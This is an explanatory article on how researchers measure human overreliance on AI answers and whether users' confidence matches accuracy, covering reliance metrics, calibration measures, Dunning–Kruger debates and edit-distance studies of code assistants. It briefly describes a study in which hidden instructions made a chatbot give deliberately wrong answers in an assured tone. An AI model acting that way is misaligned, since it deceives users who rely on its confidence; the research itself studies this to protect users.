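# Overreliance on AI answers: does users' confidence match the accuracy of what they copy?

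## What counts as relying too much on an AI answer?

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's answer when that answer is wrong. Psychologists and researchers in human–computer interaction study it by giving people questions and an AI assistant, then counting how often people adopt the assistant's right answers and how often they adopt its wrong ones. Many also ask people how sure they are of the answers they submitted. A person may copy an answer while doubting it, or may copy a wrong answer and feel certain of it, which leaves them little reason to check it again.

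A lawyer in a similar Oregon court case cited cases that AI had invented, Gizmodo reported. By his account, his staff had asked Google whether the cases were real, and its AI-generated reply confirmed that they were. The three judges set a price of $500 per invented citation and twice that for every made-up quotation or misstated point of law, which came to $16,500, but they capped the fine at $10,000. Nobody measured how confident the staff were, but if the lawyer's account is right, they thought to check the cases and then accepted a second wrong AI answer.

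### Reliance, trust and two kinds of confidence

Reliance means using the AI's answer as one's own, in whole or in part. It is something a person does, so an observer can record it without asking how the person feels. (With longer written answers, researchers can grade it by how much of the AI's wording survives.)

Trust is the user's belief that the AI is generally dependable. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines it as an attitude: the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust makes people more likely to rely on an AI, but it doesn't determine whether they do. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank client, who may distrust an adviser but still follow the advice because it seems the best option available, or may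 trust the adviser in general but reject a particular suggestion.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's questionnaire scores for inclination to rely on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425). The scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice, so a questionnaire is a poor substitute for observing what they do.

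A user's confidence is how sure they are that the answer they submitted is correct. It differs from trust, which concerns the AI itself. Schemmer and colleagues measured confidence by asking "How confident do you feel in your decision?" on a seven-point scale; other researchers use a slider from 0 to 100.

Model confidence is the AI's own certainty about its answer. An AI system may express it as a number or only through its wording, and the wording can be worthless as a sign of accuracy. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used hidden instructions to make a chatbot give deliberately wrong answers in an assured tone, with a short rationale. To users, model confidence appeared high on these answers.

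In the Oregon case, using the citations in the filing was reliance, and the unqualified affirmation on the screen was model confidence. We can't infer from the filing how dependable the staff thought Google was in general, or how sure they were of those particular citations.

### Right or wrong, accepted or rejected

An AI's answer is right or wrong, and the user accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) calls accepting an answer "adherence" and rejecting it "overriding", and either can be correct or wrong. The numbers in the table are for an invented user who asks an AI 100 questions, 80 of which it answers correctly.

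| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** (80) | Correct adherence: 78 | Underreliance: 2 |
| **AI is wrong** (20) | Overreliance: 16 | Correct overriding: 4 |

This user accepts 94 of 100 answers, but that rate doesn't show how well the user tells right answers from wrong ones. Measuring that requires a separate rate for each kind of error. Overreliance is the share of wrong answers that the user accepts, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Underreliance is the share of right answers that the user rejects, here 2 of 80, or 2.5%.

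If the AI improves until it gets 95 of the 100 answers right, and the user accepts 4 of the 5 wrong ones, overreliance is still 80%. The user catches the same share of errors as before, but only 4 errors get through instead of 16. The percentage measures the user's vigilance, but assessing the consequences requires the number of errors accepted.

A user who accepts most of an AI's wrong answers can still outscore it. If the questions are yes-or-no, rejecting a wrong answer produces the right one, so with the weaker AI the user finishes with 78 + 4 = 82 correct answers. The AI alone would have scored 80, so the user does better despite accepting 16 of its 20 wrong answers. With the better AI and the same two error rates, the user finishes with about 93.6 correct, slightly below the AI's own 95. Schoeffer and colleagues built their framework around this difference between how people rely on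 AI and how good their decisions turn out to be, which they think the research literature too often blurs.

In the table, 16 of the 94 answers the user copied from the weaker AI were wrong, or 17%. A user who felt 83% sure of every copied answer would be well calibrated, meaning that their confidence would match the share that was correct, even though they accepted four of every five wrong answers the AI gave. So a high overreliance rate doesn't show that users are overconfident.

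In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 359 people worked through seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer that comes to mind before the right one. For 238 of them, the page included an optional chatbot running GPT-4o, which gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one at random on each puzzle. Shaw and Nave measured the follow rate, the share of consulted AI answers that users adopted, and counted the rest as overridden. When people consulted the chatbot, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

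That rate covers only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot, and they opened it on only slightly more than half of the puzzles. Across all puzzles for which the chatbot had a planted error ready, people both asked it and followed its answer on roughly 42%.

Splitting the results by whether the AI was right can also change whether a remedy appears to work. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. Explanations made people somewhat more likely to follow advice, which raised the overall score, but didn't help them catch more errors.

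The two-by-two table works best for yes-or-no questions. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave people four options per question. One question was which single man-eating animal has caused the most deaths. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, and the chatbot's planted error was the Anopheles mosquito. A participant could reject the mosquito and still pick one of the two other wrong options. Yazan and colleagues therefore recorded agreement with the chatbot, accuracy, confidence and trust as separate variables.

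### What the person would have answered anyway

A follow rate measures how often users' answers match the AI's, but they can match without the AI having influenced the user. The wrong answers that Shaw and Nave planted were the mistakes the puzzles tempt people to make. Participants without a chatbot got only 45.8% of the puzzles right, so some of those who "followed" a wrong answer would probably have given it anyway. When the chatbot was set to give wrong answers, accuracy was 31.5%, about 14 points lower. That loss is serious, but much smaller than a follow rate of 80% might suggest, partly because many people never opened the chat.

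To tell whether an AI's answer changed a person's answer or just happened to match it, researchers use the judge-advisor system, a design from the study of human advice. The participant answers first, then sees the AI's answer, then answers again. Schemmer and colleagues used this design in a study where 199 people (after one exclusion) each classified 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake. For each review, participants gave a verdict and a confidence rating, saw a text classifier's verdict, and could then revise their own verdict and rating. The researchers picked the reviews so that the classifier was right on exactly half.

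With two possible verdicts there are eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four in which the AI agrees with the person's first answer. If all three verdicts coincide, nobody can tell whom the person relied on, and if the person abandons a verdict that the AI has just confirmed, "reliance" seems the wrong word for it. Two ratios cover the cases that remain:

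- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person starts wrong and the AI is right, the share in which the person ends up right.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the person starts right and the AI is wrong, the share in which the person stays right.

A perfect judge of advice would score 100% on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Participants who saw only the classifier's verdict scored 29.6% on relative AI reliance, meaning they kept a wrong answer despite good advice about 70% of the time. They scored 71.9% on relative self-reliance, meaning they gave up a right answer for bad advice about 28% of the time. For a second group, the researchers highlighted the words that had influenced the classifier. This group's relative AI reliance was higher, at 38.9%, a difference right at the conventional threshold of statistical significance. Its relative self-reliance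 was about the same, at 69.5%.

People in the hotel study mostly erred by relying too little on the AI, while Shaw and Nave's participants erred strongly towards relying on it too much. The difference may have more than one cause. A classifier that labels a review "fake" is much less persuasive than a chatbot that talks the user through a puzzle, and people in the hotel study had already committed to an answer before they received any advice.

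Researchers haven't agreed on which cases to count as overreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used the plain two-by-two view, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a scheme that tracks whether the AI's influence helps or harms. If someone starts with a wrong answer, receives wrong advice and ends with a wrong answer, the plain view counts this as overreliance, but Schemmer and colleagues' ratios leave it out. Two papers could therefore report quite different amounts of overreliance from identical data. Leaving out these cases is a problem for studying confidence, because a person whose mistake an AI has just confirmed may well become surer of it, which is roughly what the Oregon lawyer described.

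### When people ask the AI first

In 20 of the 22 experiments in that review, people answered before seeing the advice. Outside the laboratory, many people ask a chatbot before forming any view, so neither ratio can be computed because there is no first answer to compare with. Schoeffer and colleagues raise this objection. They also object that people who have committed to an answer may anchor on it and resist advice they would otherwise have taken. The design also makes everyone think about the question first, a step that hurried users skip.

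Showing participants an AI-generated answer also leaves out their decision to ask for one. Shaw told PsyPost that this differs from letting people decide "whether, when, and how to consult a live AI assistant", and he urged researchers to use real, optional assistants. But people who choose to open the chat may be the ones who find the puzzle hard or already trust chatbots, so the rate at which they follow its answers can't be generalized to everyone else. Yazan and colleagues avoided this problem by showing everyone the chatbot's answer from the start, but their participants hadn't asked for it.

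When a study doesn't record people's answers before they see the AI's, researchers need another baseline. Shaw and Nave used a separate group with no AI. Comparing the groups shows how much a wrong AI answer lowers accuracy on average, but not which people would have solved the puzzle on their own.

### Autopilots, ships and gauges

Concern about overreliance predates chatbots. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, divided the ways people deal with automated systems into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. By misuse they meant overreliance. Disuse, the rejection of a capable system, corresponds to underreliance. Lee and See illustrated misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation malfunctioned. The crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Lee and See also used "calibration" to mean how well a person's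 trust matches a machine's capabilities, whereas studies of confidence use the word to mean how well a person's certainty matches their accuracy.

Researchers have measured overreliance in experiments on what they named automation bias. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flight task, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. Skitka counted omission errors, in which students missed an event that the aid failed to announce, and commission errors, in which they obeyed a wrong directive. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives.

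Commission errors count as overreliance in the two-by-two table. The table has no cell for omission errors, although a chatbot's answer can mislead in a similar way by leaving something out.

These students underestimated the accuracy of the aid's directives, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, yet they obeyed most of the wrong ones. They did so even though they knew that the gauges on the screen in front of them were always accurate. Still, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 for those without it.

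## How is the match between confidence and accuracy measured?

"Confidence tracks accuracy" can mean that people's level of confidence matches how often they are right (calibration), or that they are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones (discrimination).

Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that researchers often conflate the two. Inconsistent terms add to the confusion, since discrimination is also called "resolution" and "metacognitive sensitivity" (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2025). Fleming and Lau also list "metacognitive accuracy" as a name for it, but some recent papers on AI use that phrase for the error in people's estimates of their own scores.

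### Two users who copy ten answers

Suppose that two users each copy ten answers from an AI, and that six of the ten are right. User A reports 80% confidence in every answer. User B reports 90% on each of the six right answers and 65% on each of the four wrong ones. Four common measures give these results:

| Measure | User A | User B | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 20 points | 20 points | 0 |
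| Expected calibration error | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.28 | 0.175 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 |

The simplest is overconfidence:

Overconfidence = average confidence − share correct

Both users average 80% confidence and get 60% of their answers right, so both are overconfident by 20 points. Opposite errors cancel in this measure, so someone who is overconfident by 30 points on half their answers and underconfident by 30 points on the rest would score zero.

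Expected calibration error stops some of that cancelling. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, apply it to model confidence, but the formula works for people too. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of 10 points each, and finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin:

Expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |share correct in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

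The result is the average gap between a person's confidence and their accuracy at that level of confidence. All of User A's answers fall in one bin, where the gap is 0.20. User B's answers fall in two bins, with gaps of 0.10 and 0.65. Weighting each gap by the share of answers in its bin gives 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.32.

B has the higher calibration error, even though A was surer than B of every wrong answer, because A's wrong answers share a bin with the right ones and their errors partly cancel. The result also depends on the choice of bins. With only two bins, one for each half of the scale, all ten of B's answers would fall in the same bin and B's calibration error would drop to 0.20, the same as A's.

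The Brier score avoids bins by scoring each answer separately:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and one very confident mistake raises the score more than several mild ones. A scores 0.28 and B scores 0.175. Someone who reported 50% confidence in every answer would score 0.25, which is better than A's score.

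Fleming and Lau show that the score equals the variance of the outcomes plus a calibration term minus resolution, which measures how much the share correct differs between confidence levels. For A that gives 0.24 + 0.04 − 0 = 0.28, and for B 0.24 + 0.175 − 0.24 = 0.175. B's calibration term is over four times as large as A's, but B still has the better score because its resolution is as high as it can be.

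AUC measures discrimination alone. It pairs every right answer with every wrong one and counts how often the right answer got more confidence:

AUC = (pairs in which the right answer got more confidence + half of the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. B is more confident in the right answer in all 24, which gives an AUC of 1.0. A is equally confident in both answers in every pair, which gives an AUC of 0.5, the same as random ratings would produce on average. AUC depends only on the order of the confidence ratings, not on how high they are. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of someone who discriminates perfectly but is massively overconfident, because they report 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one.

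Which user's confidence is the better match depends on what the confidence is for, so it can't be reduced to a single number. If each user has time to check four answers, B can check the four with the lowest ratings and find every error. A can only pick at random and will find 1.6 errors on average. But if they have to decide whether the whole batch is good enough to send to a client, they'll be misled by the same amount.

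B's problem is also easier to fix. *Beyond Accuracy* notes that calibration can often be improved afterwards by fitting a formula that converts stated confidence into something closer to the real success rate. Relabelling A's 80% as 60% would reduce A's calibration error to zero, but A would still not know which four answers were wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) warns that model confidence can also fail to separate right answers from wrong ones, and reports that confidence on the two overlapped heavily in some datasets.

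### One rating at the end, or one for each answer

A researcher could instead wait until the end and ask, "How many of the ten did you get right?" A and B would presumably both say eight, and the researcher would learn only that both had overestimated by two. Fleming and Lau point out more generally that a single rating can't separate a habit of rating oneself highly from an inability to tell good answers from bad. But an overall estimate takes a few seconds, doesn't interrupt the task, and resembles a judgement people make when they finish a piece of work.

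Averaging such estimates can hide individual errors. In *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) asked 665 economics students in Moscow, halfway through an exam, to predict their grade out of 100. The average prediction was 38.6 and the average grade was 39.8, but the gap between prediction and grade had a standard deviation of 13 points, so many students' predictions were far from their actual grades.

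Ratings of each answer can show both calibration and discrimination if there are enough answers. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a study of 704 people, used a six-question final test and collected both kinds of rating. People who had used an AI assistant without any added feedback underestimated their score by about half a question on average, and their average AUC was 0.70. AUC compares the ratings of right answers with those of wrong ones, so it can't be calculated for someone who got everything right or everything wrong. That ruled out 63 of the 137 people in this group. Among the rest, someone with five right answers and one wrong could go from an AUC of 1 to 0 if only the rating of the wrong answer changed.

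When each person gives only a few answers, some researchers pool all participants' answers and calculate the correlation between confidence and accuracy. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) did so because each participant completed only four tasks, and it recommends that future studies use more. A pooled correlation can be positive because more accurate people are more confident in general, even if no one can tell their own good answers from their bad ones.

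In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) avoided the worst of these problems by using 20 questions from a law school admission test. Participants rated each answer as they went and estimated their total score at the end.

### Scales that aren't percentages

Fernandes and colleagues had users rate their confidence in each answer on a slider with 100 steps, from "unsure" to "certain". A user who picks step 80 hasn't claimed to have an 80% chance of being right. The problem with treating steps as percentages is clearest at the bottom of the scale. The sample question in the paper has five options, so a guess is right 20% of the time. If the steps were read as percentages, a user who guessed and honestly moved the slider all the way to "unsure" would look underconfident by 20 points.

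People may also avoid the bottom of a confidence scale. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, gave 151 students and graduates visual puzzles with two possible solutions and asked them to rate their certainty from 1 ("very uncertain") to 4 ("very certain"). The weakest participants did little better than chance, yet their average rating was about 2.3, near the middle. This may not be overconfidence, because the strongest participants gave about the same rating when they got a puzzle wrong. McIntosh and colleagues suggest that people may read the lowest rating as "I'm sure this is wrong" rather than "I'm guessing".

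Verbal labels are even harder to convert to percentages. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had language models choose among seven labels, they spaced the labels evenly from 0 for "very low" to 1 for "very high". Under that conversion, anyone who says "very high" and is right 95% of the time counts as overconfident by 5 points, only because "very high" was set to 100%. Measuring calibration requires either confidence stated as a percentage or a debatable conversion, whereas AUC uses only the order of the ratings and so works with sliders, labels and seven-point scales.

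When people rate their confidence as a percentage, their accuracy limits how overconfident they can be. Someone who is right 95% of the time can be overconfident by at most 5 points, but underconfident by as many as 95. A better AI therefore reduces the largest possible overconfidence among people who copy it, whether or not they get better at judging its answers. Looking only at planted errors that people adopted can exaggerate overconfidence. All of those answers are wrong, so any confidence above zero counts as overconfidence, and a doubtful user who says 30% is scored as overconfident by 30 points. Comparing those ratings with the same people's ratings of right answers is more informative.

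Overall estimates also reach the top of the scale. Fernandes and colleagues' statistical model treats an estimate of 20 out of 20 as a minimum, because participants couldn't enter a higher number however sure they felt.

### Why low scorers seem to overestimate most

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who scored in the bottom quarter on a logic test, around the 12th percentile, on average placed themselves at the 68th. They argued that people who lack a skill are also unable to see that they lack it. At least part of this well-known "Dunning–Kruger effect" comes from the way researchers calculate it.

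Suppose everyone taking a 20-question test has the same ability, would average 12 correct answers over many tests, and estimates a score of 13. On one test, luck spreads their scores from 8 to 16. Those who scored 8 overestimated by five, and those who scored 16 underestimated by three. The low scorers seem unaware of their weaknesses, although everyone has the same ability and gave the same estimate. This pattern arises because each person's score, which is partly luck, is used both to rank them and to calculate their error. Statisticians call the underlying phenomenon regression to the mean.

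The remedy is to rank people by skill on one set of questions and measure their performance and confidence on another. McIntosh and colleagues used 48 puzzles for the first and another 90 for the second. Less skilled people still overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of −0.42 between skill and the error in people's estimated scores. The researchers attribute this to vague overall estimates, which tend towards the middle of the scale whatever the person's real score.

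When rating individual answers, low performers were less confident than high performers. They were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but they had less information to go on and used it about as efficiently as anyone else.

Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, find more support for the original Dunning–Kruger explanation. They agree that a sensible person who expects a decent score beforehand, and can't be sure how each question went, will shift their estimate towards that expectation, and that this alone makes low scorers overestimate. But in two studies of about 4,000 people each, a model fitted the results better if it assumed that low scorers were also worse at judging whether each answer was right.

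Both teams therefore think low scorers discriminate less well between their right and wrong answers, but they disagree about whether this causes the overestimation. McIntosh and colleagues have more direct evidence because they collected a rating for every answer in the main test, whereas Jansen and colleagues used a model to infer this ability from how estimated totals vary with real ones. But McIntosh and colleagues' sample was much smaller and came mostly from one university.

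Magnus and Peresetsky go further than either team and call the whole effect a statistical artefact. A student who usually scores 95 or more can guess far too low but only slightly too high, and the opposite is true of a student who usually scores near zero. Their model, which contains only random error and the limits of the scale, reproduced the familiar pattern. The model's main version fitted less well at high grades, where they had few students.

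### Paying people for honest ratings

People might exaggerate their confidence, or just not think about it much, so some researchers pay for accurate ratings. The payment has to make honesty the best policy. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, studied a popular scheme called the binarized scoring rule, which sets a person's chance of winning a fixed prize. For someone who reports confidence q in an answer, the chances are:

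- 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right
- 1 − q² if the answer is wrong

Reporting your true confidence gives you a slightly better chance of winning than overstating or understating it. Suppose you believe you have an 80% chance of being right. If you report 80%, you win 96% of the time when you're right and 36% of the time when you're wrong, or 84% overall. If you report 70%, your overall chance is 83%, and if you report 100%, it's 80%.

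The chance of losing is the squared difference between the user's stated confidence in an answer and the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if it is wrong), so this rule in effect rewards people according to their Brier score. User A would win 72% of the time and User B 82.5%. If A reported 60% confidence in each answer, A's chance of winning would rise by only four points, to 76%.

In practice, explaining the rule made people less honest. Danz and colleagues told participants the true probability of an event and asked them to report it. Participants who saw exactly how each report would affect their chances of winning often gave a number closer to the middle, and honesty was highest when the researchers withheld those figures. In an earlier version of the work, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson put the error rate with full information at over 40% and found that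 only 15% of participants consistently reported the truth.

This bias could hide overconfidence. If it pulls A's stated confidence from 80% to 70%, half of A's overconfidence disappears from the data. Danz and colleagues found a similar effect when they repeated a well-known study of gender and competition. Men were more overconfident than women when participants didn't see the payoff figures, and the difference vanished when they did.

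Rewarding people for accurate reporting may not be worth the trouble in online studies. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (2021) compared two incentive schemes with a flat fee and found no average difference in how accurately people reported probabilities they had been given. The flat fee also took the least time.

Simpler bonuses can also distort predictions. Magnus and Peresetsky's students earned an extra point if their prediction was within three points of their grade, and they needed 25 to pass the course. On the last exam of the year, many predicted a grade between 21 and 27 so that the extra point would turn a 24 into a pass. Magnus and Peresetsky left that exam out of their analysis.

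In their second study, Fernandes and colleagues promised £0.50 to people whose estimated total was close to their real score, though they eventually paid everyone. The bonus gave people a reason to think about their total, but not to answer honestly on the slider after each question.

### Rating the AI, oneself or the pair

The question "How confident are you that your response is correct?" is about a person's own work when they answer without an AI, but largely about the AI when they have copied its response. Fernandes and colleagues separated the two in their first study by asking for three estimates after the test. On average, people thought they had got 16.5 of the 20 questions right with ChatGPT, that they would have got 11.6 right without it, and that ChatGPT would have got 17.7 right on its own. These estimates differ enough that a vague question about "your performance" could produce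 very different answers depending on how people read it.

User A's ten identical ratings are what we'd expect from someone who trusts the AI to be right about 80% of the time and doesn't examine individual answers. User B must have noticed something about the particular answers.

Pooling copied answers with a user's own can make this kind of general trust look like an ability to spot the AI's mistakes. Suppose a user copies ten answers, nine of them right, and reports 90% confidence in each. They also work out ten answers themselves, get five right, and report 60% confidence in each. Their AUC over all 20 answers is about 0.74, but for the copied answers alone it is 0.5, because they were equally sure of all ten. They know that the AI is more accurate than they are, but they can't tell which of its answers are wrong. To measure whether users can tell, researchers need to calculate AUC for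 the copied answers separately.

Measuring this match requires a record of who wrote what, because people may not remember accurately. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), participants later had to say whether they or the AI had come up with an idea, and which of them had elaborated it. When one had come up with the idea and the other had elaborated it, participants were hardly more confident about where the idea came from when they were right than when they were wrong.

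AI help also changes how many answers are right, and AUC tends to rise and fall with accuracy. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of someone who guesses every answer. That person is right only by chance, so they have no basis for being more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. A group with an AI and a group without one may therefore differ in AUC even if both are equally good at judging their own answers.

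People who do better at a task also tend to be better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and psychologists correct for this with a measure called meta-d′. The ordinary d′ measures how well someone tells two kinds of case apart, such as genuine and fake reviews. Meta-d′ is the d′ that a perfect judge of their own answers would need to produce the person's confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the share of the available information that the person used when rating their confidence, so a ratio of 0.7 means they used 70% of it.

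The standard method needs two-option questions and many responses. To use it, McIntosh and colleagues cut their puzzles from four options to two and collected 90 ratings per person. Servajean and Servajean add that recent work has cast doubt on whether the ratio is fully independent of accuracy and general confidence. The calculation also assumes that the answer and the confidence rating draw on the same person's evidence, but when a user copies an AI's answer, d′ mostly reflects the AI's performance, while the rating reflects the user's own judgment of the answer.

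## What does comparing people's answers with the AI's output show?

Someone who writes a paragraph or a piece of code with an AI assistant may never clearly accept or reject its answer. They might paste it in and reword half of it, or read it and type their own version. Researchers can estimate how much of the AI's output ended up in the final version by comparing the two, without relying on anyone's memory. Most of this research concerns programming, where the assistant's suggestions and the finished code are easy to log and experts can check the result for faults.

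### Counting the edits

The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. For example, turning "abs" into "real" takes four changes. Inserting "r" and "e" at the front gives "reabs", substituting "l" for "b" gives "reals", and deleting the "s" gives "real".

To make sure that no shorter route exists, a computer starts with the smallest pieces of the two texts and works up. Each cell in this table gives the distance between the text at the left of its row and the text at the top of its column:

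| | (nothing) | r | re | rea | real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(nothing)** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **a** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **ab** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **abs** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The top row and the left column simply count letters. Every other number is the lowest of three options:

- the number above it plus 1, for a deletion
- the number to its left plus 1, for an insertion
- the number diagonally above and to the left, plus 1 for a substitution if the last letters of the two texts differ, or plus nothing if they match

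The bottom-right cell holds the answer, 4.

Four changes transform a short word but hardly alter a long program, so researchers usually normalise the distance by dividing it by the length of the longer text. A normalised distance of 0 means the texts are identical, and 1 means none of the original remains.

Suppose an assistant writes `os.path.abspath(p)` in Python, and the user changes it to `os.path.realpath(p)`. The two texts have 18 and 19 characters, and they differ only in "abs" and "real". The normalised distance is 4/19, or about 0.21.

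Changing `abspath` to `realpath` can close a security hole in a function that should open files only if they are inside one permitted folder. Both versions work out a file's full address and remove any ".." steps that lead out of the folder. But only `realpath` follows symbolic links, which are entries in a folder that point to a file somewhere else. With `abspath`, a link inside the permitted folder can lead to a secret file outside it. In a function 200 characters long, this change takes four character edits and gives a normalised distance of 0.02, which looks like plain copying.

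A large distance can be just as misleading. The one-line function `def f(p): return open(p)` opens any file. Renaming `p` to `file_path` in both places takes 16 insertions and makes the line 40 characters long, so the normalised distance is 0.40. That is almost twice the distance for the security fix, but the function still does what it did before.

Comparing the structure of the code doesn't fully solve this problem. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tried a measure that ignores changes to names, values and formatting. It would rightly ignore the renamed variable, but it would probably also ignore the switch from `abspath` to `realpath`, since only a name changes there too.

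People often query an assistant several times before they submit an answer, so researchers compare the final answer with every output the person received and keep the smallest distance, which identifies the output the person most likely started from. But each extra output can only lower that distance or leave it unchanged, so someone who asks ten times is more likely to have a close match by chance than someone who asks once. An answer that combines two outputs may be far from both. A user who spots a fault, asks the assistant to correct it and pastes the new version has a distance of 0, the same as a user who pasted the first output without reading it.

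### Five programming tasks with a 2022 assistant

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023), which first appeared in 2022, is the best-known use of edit distance to study reliance on AI. Its assistant ran codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI code-completion model that later models have long since surpassed.

The researchers recruited 54 people, of whom 47 passed a short screening question and stayed to the end. About two-thirds were undergraduates and 15% were professionals. The researchers randomly assigned 33 people to work with the assistant and 14 to work without it. Everyone could search the web. Users could copy code from the assistant's panel into their answers, and the software logged each query, output and copy.

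Participants had up to two hours for six tasks. Perry and colleagues dropped one of these from the analysis because its wording was too vague. For the other five, they recorded what share of the assistant's outputs people copied, and whether the finished code was secure:

| Task | Outputs copied, users without security experience | Outputs copied, users with security experience | Security of finished code |
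|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a string (Python) | 22.4% | 9.2% | Worse with the assistant |
| Sign a message (Python) | 15.0% | 16.7% | Secure: 3% with, 22% without |
| Open files in one folder only (Python) | 5.0% | 4.7% | Secure: 9% with, 29% without |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 25.3% | 6.7% | Insecure: 36% with, 7% without |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 0% | 0% | No large difference |

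People with security experience copied much less on the encryption and database tasks, but about as much as other participants on the remaining tasks. Only ten of the 33 people who used the assistant had taken a security class, so a few people could have produced these differences.

The copy rate measures the share of the assistant's outputs that users pasted, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean that few users copied. Assistant users sent an average of 4.6 queries per task. If each of them pasted only one output, the copy rate would be about 22%. The 22.4% rate on the encryption task could therefore mean that almost everyone pasted something, or that a few people pasted a lot.

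Counting copied outputs also misses any influence the assistant has without copying. Two of the researchers watched the screen recordings and traced each security mistake to its source. On the folder task, people copied about 5% of outputs, yet the assistant played a part in 73% of users' failures to handle symbolic links properly, counting by user. On the C task, nobody copied any output directly, partly because the assistant kept producing code in other languages. But 15% of its users still made integer overflow mistakes in which it played a part. In these mistakes, a number grows too large for the space set aside for it. Another 3% made the same mistake without its involvement. People had evidently adopted the assistant's approach without copying its exact text.

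The overall effect on security is less certain than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract states that people with the assistant wrote "significantly less secure code", but in a model that pooled the tasks, the effect had a p-value of 0.056, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The effect on the encryption task did not meet the stricter threshold used when researchers run several tests at once, and the differences on the signing and folder tasks each had a p-value of about 0.1. The clearest result comes from the database task, where about 12 of the 33 assistant users left their code open to SQL injection, an attack that sends unauthorized commands to a database through an input field. Only one of the 14 people without the assistant did so.

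### The 87% figure

Perry and colleagues calculated the normalised edit distance between each finished answer and the closest AI output the user had received. They report that 87% of secure answers required significant edits, while distances for partly secure and insecure answers varied widely. They suggest that users may need to make informed changes to an assistant's output, rather than trust it blindly, to get secure code. The 87% figure is weak evidence for this, though it may well be true.

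The 87% figure is based on few answers. The paper's percentages imply that the assistant group gave about 31 secure answers out of a possible 165, and about 27 of those were heavily edited. Seven of the 31 came from the C task, where people copied nothing. If all seven count as heavily edited, then about 20 of the 24 secure answers on the other four tasks were heavily edited, or 83%.

The paper also doesn't say how large an edit must be to count as significant. It uses a normalised distance of 0.25, but only to decide whether a query closely resembled the task's wording or the assistant's previous output. By that standard, a line in which `abspath` was changed to `realpath` would count as close to the original even when compared on its own. The researchers released their data, so others could test how much the result depends on the threshold.

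The word "edits" also implies that people started with the assistant's code and improved it, but the distance could also be large if they ignored the assistant and wrote their own. Some people in Perry and colleagues' study may have done this. Some solved the folder task securely because they already knew how to resolve a file's true address, or found out on the web. Those who signed messages securely used a deterministic method or a library that the assistant was unlikely to choose.

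The most serious problem with the 87% figure is that it depends on how often the assistant produced secure code. If an assistant never produces secure code, every secure answer must differ from its outputs, however careless its users are. But if 95% of its outputs are secure and users paste everything unread, nearly all their secure answers will have a distance of 0. The 87% therefore at least partly reflects how rarely the Codex model got these tasks right, and we shouldn't expect a similar number from a model of late 2026.

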